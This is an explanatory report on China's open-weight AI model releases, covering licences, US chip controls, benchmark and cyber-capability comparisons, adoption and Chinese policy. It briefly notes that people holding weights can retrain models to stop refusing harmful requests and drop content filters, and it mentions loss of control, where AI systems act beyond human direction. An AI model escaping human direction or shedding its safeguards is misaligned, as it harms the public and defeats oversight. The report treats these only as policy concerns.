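# What China's open-weight AI releases show about its development priorities

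## What are open-weight models, and why do they matter to the question of limits on AI?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with open weights, and Chinese companies have since released many of their strongest models the same way, with encouragement from the Chinese government. Leading US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's own service. People debating international limits on advanced AI have begun to treat the Chinese releases as evidence of what Beijing would or would not agree to.

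### What a download contains

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good. Developing a model produces a file of these weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

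Customers often use a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model on the provider's computers. The provider can monitor or refuse requests, change or withdraw the model, and close accounts. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), but the altered copy stays on the provider's computers.

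Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without going through a provider. A hospital can use it on patient records that aren't allowed to leave the building. A university can retrain it for a language the developer neglected, or study its internal workings, which an API does not expose. Anyone with the weights can also share altered copies, retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests, and leave out any content filters the developer ran alongside it.

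Not everyone who is allowed to run an open-weight model has the hardware to do so. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese open models that range from about a billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to about a trillion. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Graham Webster, 2026) notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. In practice, then, running an open model often requires a data centre, which a company or government may own and others can rent space in.

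A developer that releases a model's weights gives up mostly oversight and control of how the model is used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai, states that the developer can no longer see who uses the model, trace misuse to its source, or ensure that AI-generated text and images are labelled. Fine-tuning the model, even on harmless data, sometimes weakens its safeguards without the user intending it.

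A developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. Flaws are harder to fix too, because the publisher can only offer a new version and hope that people switch, whereas the provider of a closed model can fix it for every customer at once. Tse and colleagues call open releases "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Models published before any future agreement on AI takes effect will therefore stay in circulation.

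People often call these models "open source", but most don't meet the Open Source Initiative's formal definition of open-source AI. It requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It also requires terms that let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Most developers who publish weights withhold the data and the training code, and some attach conditions to the licence. Webster explains that Chinese officials currently use "open source" to refer to open weights, though the phrase has a broader meaning and a longer history. What developers withhold matters to the argument about limits because a developer that publishes its weights gives rivals a finished model they can learn a good deal from, but keeps the data, code, staff and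 chips it will use to make the next one.

### The chips

Chips are also the part of the business that the US government has tried hardest to control. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making them. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the logic as a cascade from chips to the software and machinery for producing them, and then to the components of that machinery. The chip designer Nvidia responded with versions that fell just under the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia's H800, which DeepSeek used, had a slower link between chips (400 gigabytes a second, down from 600). BIS restricted the H800 in 2023, Nvidia brought out the H20, and in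 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. President Trump's administration required a licence for the H20 and then, in August 2025, approved its sale in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 Trump promised to allow the stronger H200 for a 25% fee, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its near-automatic refusals with case-by-case review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation in the third quarter of 2026, but by mid-November it had stopped shipping them, according to a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That same week BIS extended its controls to rented computing. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data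 centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The dispute

Some proposals would cap how capable AI systems may become, or ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Any such limit needs China's consent, because Chinese developers could exceed a limit that bound only American ones. They are not far behind. Webster reports a Silicon Valley consensus that the leading open Chinese models trail the leading US models by roughly six months.

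Sceptics cite the releases as a reason to think China will never agree to limits on AI. They argue that a government that lets its companies give their best models to anyone, including criminals and rival armies, has already put speed ahead of caution and would be unlikely to sign a treaty that does the reverse. Webster describes a similar reaction to a July 2026 speech in which China's leader, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage open source. Some listeners concluded that China was increasing its commitment to open weights regardless of the risk. Webster thinks they misread the speech, because Xi also called for security and controllability, and for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and security.

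He also points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Because it has not done so, we can infer that officials did not regard the models published so far as an unacceptable risk. That inference covers only those models, at their level of capability. It does not establish that Beijing would refuse a limit on much more capable systems, and the two camps disagree mostly about whether that further conclusion is justified.

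### Three kinds of restriction

Part of the trouble is that the word "restriction" covers rules with quite different objects.

A release restriction governs whether a developer may publish a finished model's weights or send them abroad, but it does not restrict training. Under a strict one, a company could still build the most capable system in the world and sell access to it, as long as it kept the weights in-house.

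An export restriction governs what crosses a border, such as chips, machines, techniques or model weights. For weights, it overlaps with a release restriction, because a public download reaches every country at once. But a rule can restrict the export of weights without restricting their public release. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, did this by setting licence requirements for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted open models on the ground that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat, according to a summary of *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (Du, 2025), from the Chinese magazine Caixin. A company would therefore have needed a licence to sell such weights to one customer in China, but not to release them to everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025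 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster record that it formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. China's draft export catalogue of October 2026 also proposes export restrictions, which would limit or ban the export of 23 AI technologies.

A capability cap is a binding limit on how capable a model may be, or on its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it), whether or not anyone releases the model. A developer could comply with a cap and still publish every model it made. In principle, then, a country that allows every release could also accept a cap, and forbidding every release would not stop a country from racing in secret.

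The US chip controls complicate this, because they are export restrictions aimed at capability. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the November rule as intended to hinder companies from countries of concern in using US chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", which BIS (2026) now uses in its announcements more or less where others would write "AI". It does not mean the superintelligence that people propose to ban.) The US is trying to limit another country's training compute without its agreement, while US developers face no ceiling. This doesn't show whether Beijing would accept a cap that bound both sides.

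Limits on open releases and a cap on superintelligence also address different dangers. The case for restricting releases rests mainly on misuse, such as a stranger downloading a model, removing its safeguards and using it to attack a power grid. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing such risks an "area of mutual interest" between countries, since open models spread across borders and no single developer can control them. The case for a cap on superintelligence rests largely on loss of control, in which AI systems act beyond effective human direction. Tse and colleagues do not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, because they find no substantial evidence that it does. Z.ai, which publishes its weights, has an obvious interest in that finding. But the distinction does not depend on the finding, since a system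 could escape human direction inside the laboratory that trained it. An official could therefore consistently be alarmed about superintelligence without being alarmed about current open releases.

### When behaviour counts as evidence

Observers cannot know directly how China's leaders would respond to a serious proposal to cap AI, so they have to infer it from China's conduct. That conduct supports one theory only to the extent that it is more likely under that theory than under its rival, so checking whether it fits is not enough. Open releases fit the theory that Beijing would refuse limits, but they may fit the opposite theory nearly as well.

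Bayes' theorem, the standard rule of probability for updating a belief, makes this exact:

odds after the fact = odds before × (chance of the fact if Beijing would refuse ÷ chance of the fact if Beijing would accept)

These two examples use invented numbers and start from even odds that Beijing would refuse. In the first, a fact is 90% likely if Beijing would refuse and 80% likely if it would accept. The ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.125 to 1, and the estimate rises from 50% to about 53%. In the second, a fact is 60% likely if Beijing would refuse and 20% likely if it would accept. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the estimate rises to 75%. The first fact is more likely than the second if Beijing would refuse, but it barely changes the estimate because it is almost as likely if Beijing would accept.

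Nine or ten weak facts, each with a ratio of 1.125, would together reach 75%, but only if each were independent of the rest. Releases by Chinese companies are not independent in this sense. If a single chip shortage lies behind twenty releases, the twentieth adds almost nothing to the first.

If the fact in the first example does not appear, the estimate falls from 50% to 33%, because the chance of its not appearing is 10% under one theory and 20% under the other. On those numbers, an end to the releases would change the estimate more than their continuation would, unless companies ended them for business reasons that would apply under either theory.

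The rule does not supply the starting odds. Someone who starts at 20% moves to 22% on the first fact and 43% on the second. Two people can therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree at the end, although both should have moved in the same direction.

### Three readings of the releases

It is hard to estimate how likely China would be to publish so much if it were willing to accept limits, and the answer depends on why the releases happen. People have offered three explanations.

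One interpretation is that the releases show China puts speed and advantage in AI above restraint. Another is that they are mainly an adaptation to the chip scarcity caused by export controls. A third is that companies release weights for business reasons, whatever the state wants.

If scarce chips or business reasons would have led to the same releases anyway, we can learn little about a treaty from them. To support the view that China puts the AI race first, we would need to see conduct that scarce chips and the pursuit of profit would not have produced by themselves.

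These readings can all be true. A start-up may publish its models because it lacks the chips to serve every user itself and because a famous model attracts investors, while officials allow it because they like seeing Chinese technology used abroad. Webster names all of these motives, along with the pleasure of undercutting expensive American rivals, and Meinhardt and colleagues also find a combination of commercial ambition, limited computing power and state support. The readings differ only on how much each cause contributed and whether the releases would have gone ahead without it.

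## What have Chinese developers released, and what have they kept back?

Chinese companies were publishing model weights well before DeepSeek made the practice famous. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, released a 7-billion-parameter version of its Qwen model in August 2023 and added versions with 72 billion and 1.8 billion parameters that December, according to Wikipedia. Its engineers based the model on the architecture of Llama, Meta's open-weight family.

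DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. R1 is V3 with further training that makes it reason at length before answering. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. In June 2025 Baidu, China's main search company, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family. It had been the best-known Chinese developer keeping its models closed, and its founder, Robin Li, had argued publicly that closed models would stay ahead. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2 in July. That November, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a successor, K2 Thinking, and judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, though behind the leading US ones.

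Five of the releases below date from June to September 2026.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Total parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, Qwen-72B | Alibaba | Aug and Dec 2023 | 7 billion, 72 billion | Alibaba's own |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | DeepSeek's own |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Jan 2025 | 671 billion | MIT |
| Ernie 4.5 | Baidu | June 2025 | up to 424 billion | Apache 2.0 |
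| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | modified MIT |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 753 billion | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | own, with terms for large hosts |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Aug 2026 | 2.4 trillion | own, with terms for large hosts |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Aug 2026 | 753 billion | MIT text plus one condition |
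| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Sept 2026 | 552 billion | MIT |

The models' sizes need careful reading because nearly all the recent ones have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. The model card that Alibaba's Qwen team published with Qwen3.8-Max lists 512 experts per layer, with eleven used for each token, so only 95 billion of the 2.4 trillion parameters are active at once. The total determines how much memory a machine needs, while the active number determines roughly how much arithmetic each token takes. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, and just holding it in memory requires about twenty Nvidia H200 chips.

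Size is also a poor guide to ability. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro and would send customers' requests to V4.1-Flash, a model about a third as large. Its stated reason was that the smaller model had done better in tests "by multiple parties". PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, points out that DeepSeek published no data to support this.

### The licences

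In June 2026, Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as having "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis, and released it under the standard MIT licence. Within ten weeks, the three largest new releases from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all had custom licences.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence is aimed at companies that host the model and sell access to it. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither rule covers internal use, so a bank can run K3 for its own staff without paying Moonshot.

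Alibaba's threshold for Qwen3.8-Max is $50 million and also applies to businesses that run an "AI work assistant", according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Alibaba also wants a share of what large hosts earn from the model, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba To Introduce Revenue Sharing For Qwen 3.8-Max Open Weights*.

Z.ai instead requires any company that sells access to GLM-5.3 and has more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review, and Z.ai decides what the review involves. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, notes that this discretion means the licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, although almost no European company is large enough to be affected.

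All three licences can be enforced only through the courts. They give Moonshot legal recourse against a large American cloud company but do little to stop a criminal who has a copy of the model file. They also don't apply to the smaller models. Alibaba published the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under MIT. DeepSeek has kept using MIT for its main models, including the October update of V4.1-Flash.

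### What stayed in-house

Alibaba has published small and medium Qwen models since 2023 but kept its top tier, Max, for paying customers. It never released Qwen3-Max, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, for public download. In the Qwen 3.6 generation, it offered Max-Preview and the next tier down, Plus, only through its API, and published two much smaller models with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. Qwen3.7-Max was also closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats this as a shift towards earning revenue from the best models and notes that Alibaba began charging for its coding tool at the same time. AI Central reports that the company said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes".

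In early August 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max and announced that it would publish the weights, which it had not done for any earlier Max model, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. Alibaba released them within about a week.

Concern about the models' capabilities does not explain this sequence, because Alibaba released the weights of a far stronger model than the one it had just kept closed. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Qwen reports scores of 21.6 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max and 56.6 for the open Qwen3.8-Max.

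The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max also offers less than the paid API version. It handles only text, while the API version accepts images. Users cannot turn off its step-by-step reasoning. It processes about 262,000 tokens at a time unless users extend that limit, compared with a million by default for the API version. Alibaba's built-in tools are available only through the API.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is the main exception among the leading Chinese developers. It has not released the weights of the flagship models that run its chatbot, Doubao. It has published some weights, including those of Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, in August 2025, but nothing comparable to its best models. Beijing has left ByteDance alone, which suggests that the government is not trying to make every leading model open.

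Even the developers that publish their best models tend to sell access briefly before releasing the weights. Moonshot opened access to K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July; TechInformed confirms their release. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for up to two weeks of safety evaluation. Unannounced models are harder to know about. DeepSeek described V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new family and mentioned a forthcoming V4.1-Pro, but didn't say how far along it was. The published models therefore show only the minimum that Chinese laboratories can build.

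The developers have kept back the training data and most of the training code for all of these models. According to Wikipedia, Alibaba has neither documented the data nor released the code for its Qwen models. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Alibaba has not disclosed the data or methods behind the latest one either. Moonshot's licence covers "training code", but it only gives users rights over whatever Moonshot chooses to publish.

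GLM-5.3 shows how much this can matter. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model on tasks and feedback. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on software, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 in about two months. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had nearly the same starting point, but lacked the tasks, feedback and methods that Z.ai used to produce the gain.

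### How far behind the frontier?

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent work (carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools) into a single index. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, the highest of any open models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). The report places both in the same range as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading closed US models. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58.

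The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American government counterpart, CAISI, got a very different result in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two experiments. The first used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model has to turn each flaw into an attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code and crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the final stage. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

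In the second experiment, K3 had to break into a simulated company network with about twenty machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institutes think a human expert would need around 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best US models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

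The testers called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests on K3 because of the way Moonshot was hosting it. They also switched off the US models' safeguards to see what those models could do at most, so the comparison is with something stronger than a customer can buy. The simulated network had no defenders watching it. And although the institutes place models on a common scale of cyber ability, K3's position there rests on ExploitBench alone. (On that scale 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance at a task would have about a 91% chance with 400 points more.)

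A model that nearly ties on the index can still fall far short here, partly because an index built largely from tests that every strong model passes will show little difference between strong models. Z.ai's model card reports a score of 81.0 for GLM-5.2 on Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. That is less than eight points below the best US score. On the harder Terminal Bench 3.0, GLM-5.2 scores 4.6 and the best US model scores 34.6.

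Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the attack in about 72% of attempts, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in about 19%. On single questions the two would look almost equal. This may not fully explain K3's results, since AISI cautions that its simulated networks cannot distinguish poor planning over long stretches from the lack of one particular skill.

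Scores also depend on how developers run the tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that all of K3's published scores come from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than the US models did in similar tests. He also thinks K3 benefited from distillation, meaning training on a stronger model's outputs, and that it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical work. The Decoder gives distillation as a possible reason for the cyber gap. That is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot has seen the training data.

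By late August the July figures were out of date. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, well above K3's 32 but still well below the best US score of 78.0. Z.ai ran the test on its own model, but its figures for K3 and GLM-5.2 match the ones the governments published, so the scoring looks comparable. In Z.ai's other results, GLM-5.3 trails the best US model at using flaws but not at finding them. It scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which mostly tests finding flaws, slightly ahead of every US model in Z.ai's comparison. On ExploitGym, which requires using the flaws, it solved 105 of 869 tasks within the shorter time limit, while the best US model solved 216. As noze points out, Z.ai does not list the US models among those it ran on ExploitGym itself, and it adjusted the time limits for each model's speed, so the ExploitGym comparison is rough.

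### The lag in months

People usually express the gap between Chinese and US models as the number of months between a new Chinese model's release and that of an older US model that performs about as well. The result depends heavily on the test, even for a single model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, and cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four.

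AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2, using 70 short security tasks with five attempts at each. On AISI's simulated networks, the model only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The British institute's results agree with those of the American agency, which a sceptic might suspect of bias against Chinese models. They also show the gap shrinking, since AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

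Estimates of DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag show the same spread. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind overall, while AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks.

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag vary more. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the Artificial Analysis ranking at the time. Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind and probably six. The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust general benchmarks. The July cyber tests are a reason to trust them less, but they cover only one kind of ability, and AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw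 conclusions about anything else.

A lag of a few months can also conceal a large difference in ability. Mowshowitz says the gap is fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". In April 2026 two closed US models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 was four months behind and matched a model from just before those jumps. AISI says this result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

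All of these comparisons date from the summer of 2026 or earlier, so they exclude newer US models. The evidence from that summer fits a lag of roughly four to seven months, shorter on common coding and office tasks and longer on sustained attacks against computer systems. That is close to the six months Webster reported as the consensus in Silicon Valley.

The Chinese models are clearly cheaper to run. AISI calculated that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. After DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, Carl Franzen (2026) of the technology site VentureBeat reported that early outside tests suggested strong performance for the price but did not show a clear lead in intelligence.

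Chinese developers led in open models in the summer of 2026. Meta, Google and Nvidia still publish weights, but their open models lagged the Chinese ones in coding and agent work, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution in India. That lead may not last. The October edition of Brand and Lambert's regular survey of new open models, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026), had the short description "Western open models strike back".

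### Who uses them

The most quoted figure on adoption comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one account. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, a study of 100 trillion tokens of its traffic found that Chinese open models' share of usage rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025. The 30% share was reached only in the best weeks, and the average over the whole year was about 13%.

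OpenRouter's customers are not typical. They are developers who like to switch models and watch prices, which favors cheap Chinese models. The data leaves out a bank that contracts directly with OpenAI, and the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT or Doubao in an app. It also leaves out anyone running Qwen on their own machine, so the figure could be too high or too low. The study also counts tokens, and a model that reasons at length produces many more of them per answer than one that doesn't.

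According to AI Central, people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face by January 2026, and Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family there. eWeek reports that in August Alibaba claimed more than three billion downloads for over 460 models. Alibaba's count also includes downloads from ModelScope, its own sharing site, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

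Counts of derivatives, the altered versions that other people build and upload, also vary. AI Central gives 113,000 for Qwen, Kotasthane and colleagues give over 200,000, and Alibaba says over 300,000. The counts are from different dates and probably use different definitions, since a count can include only models that name a Qwen model as their base or everything with a Qwen tag. Many derivatives are the same model compressed to fit smaller machines, but making and uploading one still takes some work, so a derivative is better evidence of real use than a download.

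Download figures count requests for a model's files. They don't show whether anyone ran the model, for how long or for what purpose. An automated system that fetches a fresh copy every time it starts can add thousands to the count. A cloud company may download a model once and serve a million customers from that copy, and anyone who gets the files from a mirror or a colleague isn't counted.

Download totals also mostly reflect small models. About a week after Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights, noze found 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of the Flash version, which is less than half the size. Alibaba's billions of downloads likewise cover hundreds of models, many small enough for a laptop, and it published no weights for any Max model before August 2026. Qwen's lead in downloads came from models well below the frontier, in years when Alibaba kept its best ones closed.

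## What has the Chinese government said and done to encourage open source?

Official support for open source in China is older than the language models it now covers. A national plan of December 2016 encouraged research units devoted to open source, according to a timeline from the German think tank MERICS (2021). At that time, "open source" meant software whose code programmers publish for others to reuse. The following July, the State Council, China's cabinet, made "Open-Source and Open" one of the four basic principles in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The paragraph on this principle calls for companies, universities and research institutes to share their work, then covers exchanging technology between civilian and military users, but doesn't mention publishing models. Webster points out that the Google paper behind today's language models had only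 just appeared, and the drafters could not have known where it would lead.

In its 2017 plan, the government aimed to build a first-mover advantage in AI and make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also admitted that China lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips, and a country in that position has more to gain from shared code than to lose. OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, sees a security motive too. Open source helps China replace foreign code that its users can't control, and open hardware designs help it develop chips that Western sanctions can't easily stop.

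### From software to models

The 14th Five-Year Plan, which set priorities for the whole economy from 2021, supported open-source communities and encouraged companies to open up their software code, hardware designs and application services. A companion plan for the software industry aimed for two or three internationally influential open-source communities and more than ten high-quality projects by 2025, according to China Daily. The open-source measures in both plans were still mainly about software.

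The government extended its support for open source to AI models through its foreign policy. In 2023 Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles addressed to other governments. In it, China also accused unnamed countries of forming exclusive groups to hold others back. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, notes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026) that the initiative contained a single line encouraging open-source AI. China followed it in July 2025 with a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan (Thome 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). The plan's aims include promoting open-source platforms and large models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

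The most detailed national text came a month later. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI Plus" opinions, instructs ministries and provinces on spreading AI through the economy. In one item, the State Council asks officials to support open-source AI communities, gather models, tools and datasets in them, and develop projects with international influence. It also encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and academics' records of achievement. In a separate item, it promises more government funding for AI in general, but names no sum and reserves no share for open source. A later manufacturing policy, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, adds the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem (CSET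 translation).

Chinese open models were famous by March 2026, when the 15th Five-Year Plan appeared, but the plan gave them little space. Its chapter on the digital economy includes a promise to strengthen the open-source ecosystem and the mechanisms that support it, and its list of international projects includes globally open-source technology systems. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many leading models. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, aisafetychina (2026), counts 30 mentions of AI and finds that the subject has risen in importance since the previous plan. The two judgements are compatible because the plan focuses on using AI in industry and gives much less attention to building the strongest models. Premier Li Qiang was warmer in his annual work report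 to the legislature that month, saying that Chinese models were leading the global open-source ecosystem and pledging support for open-source communities.

| Document | Support for open source | Money set aside for it | Rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | A basic principle | None | None |
| 14th Five-Year Plan, 2021 | Encouragement to companies | None | Promise to improve the law on open-source intellectual property |
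| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | One line of approval | None | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Promotion of open-source platforms | None | None |
| "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | Request for incentives and academic credit | None, beyond a general promise of AI funding | None directly |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Promise of a stronger ecosystem | None | None |

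### What developers actually receive

Texts like these can still affect spending, because lower officials read them as a guide to what their superiors want. In December 2025, for example, the Shanghai Municipal Government issued *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案* (2025), a plan for building up open source that runs until December 2028. Its targets for the end of 2027 are at least one internationally influential open-source community, 100 commercial open-source companies, more than 200 good projects and over three million developers.

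Under the plan, the city will support an international open-source AI community with vouchers for computing and model use, and some subsidised computing. Each year it will pick outstanding projects to support and promote, and it encourages developers to launch them first on an open-source platform or simultaneously worldwide. It will also look for at least 50 promising projects a year and urge investment funds to back them. City-owned companies should consider open-source contributions when they promote staff. Yicai's *Shanghai Unveils Plan for China's First Open-Source Platform Targeting Global Users* adds that Shanghai intended to open a platform for overseas developers in 2026.

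Shanghai also comes closest to a legal exemption. Under its plan, regulators, including the city's internet authority, are to try out "flexible" compliance reviews for AI. When an open-source platform or project commits a minor violation, they should reduce or waive the penalty, as the national law on administrative penalties already allows. This would reassure a small team worried about a paperwork offence, but it would not protect a developer whose model caused serious harm.

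The plan gives no budget, so it is hard to say how much its support is worth. Shanghai's vouchers and leniency also can't explain the largest releases, because Alibaba and DeepSeek are based in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai in Beijing. Those cities may offer their own help. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of accounts for the Asia Society from the July conference, describes local governments across China giving AI companies office space, some computing power and access to city leaders. Central and local officials also want shares in start-ups. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the contributors, reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will support it.

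That could be a large subsidy to an open-weight developer. But the state has reasons to support DeepSeek that are unrelated to its licences, such as its fame and its skill at training models cheaply. We would need some sign that DeepSeek would lose the support by keeping a model closed before counting it as a reward for openness. ByteDance is a leading developer even though its flagship models are closed, which suggests that DeepSeek would not lose it.

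National regulation is less favourable to open developers than the policy language might suggest. China has no single AI law, but it has separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-made content. These mostly place duties on companies that offer a service to users. HSF Kramer describes a 2025 campaign against AI misuse in which the authorities removed more than 3,500 products, including apps, mini-programs and agents. A company that publishes its weights and also runs a chatbot in China must still follow the rules for the chatbot. Publishing weights alone carries fewer of these duties, which helps open developers, but this seems to be because regulators wrote the rules with online services in mind.

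### Open models in the safety framework

Meanwhile, Chinese technical bodies had begun to list open models as a source of risk. On 15 September 2025, three weeks after the AI Plus opinions became public, they released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national computer emergency response centre led the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Framework is a standards committee's technical document, and developers are not legally required to follow it.

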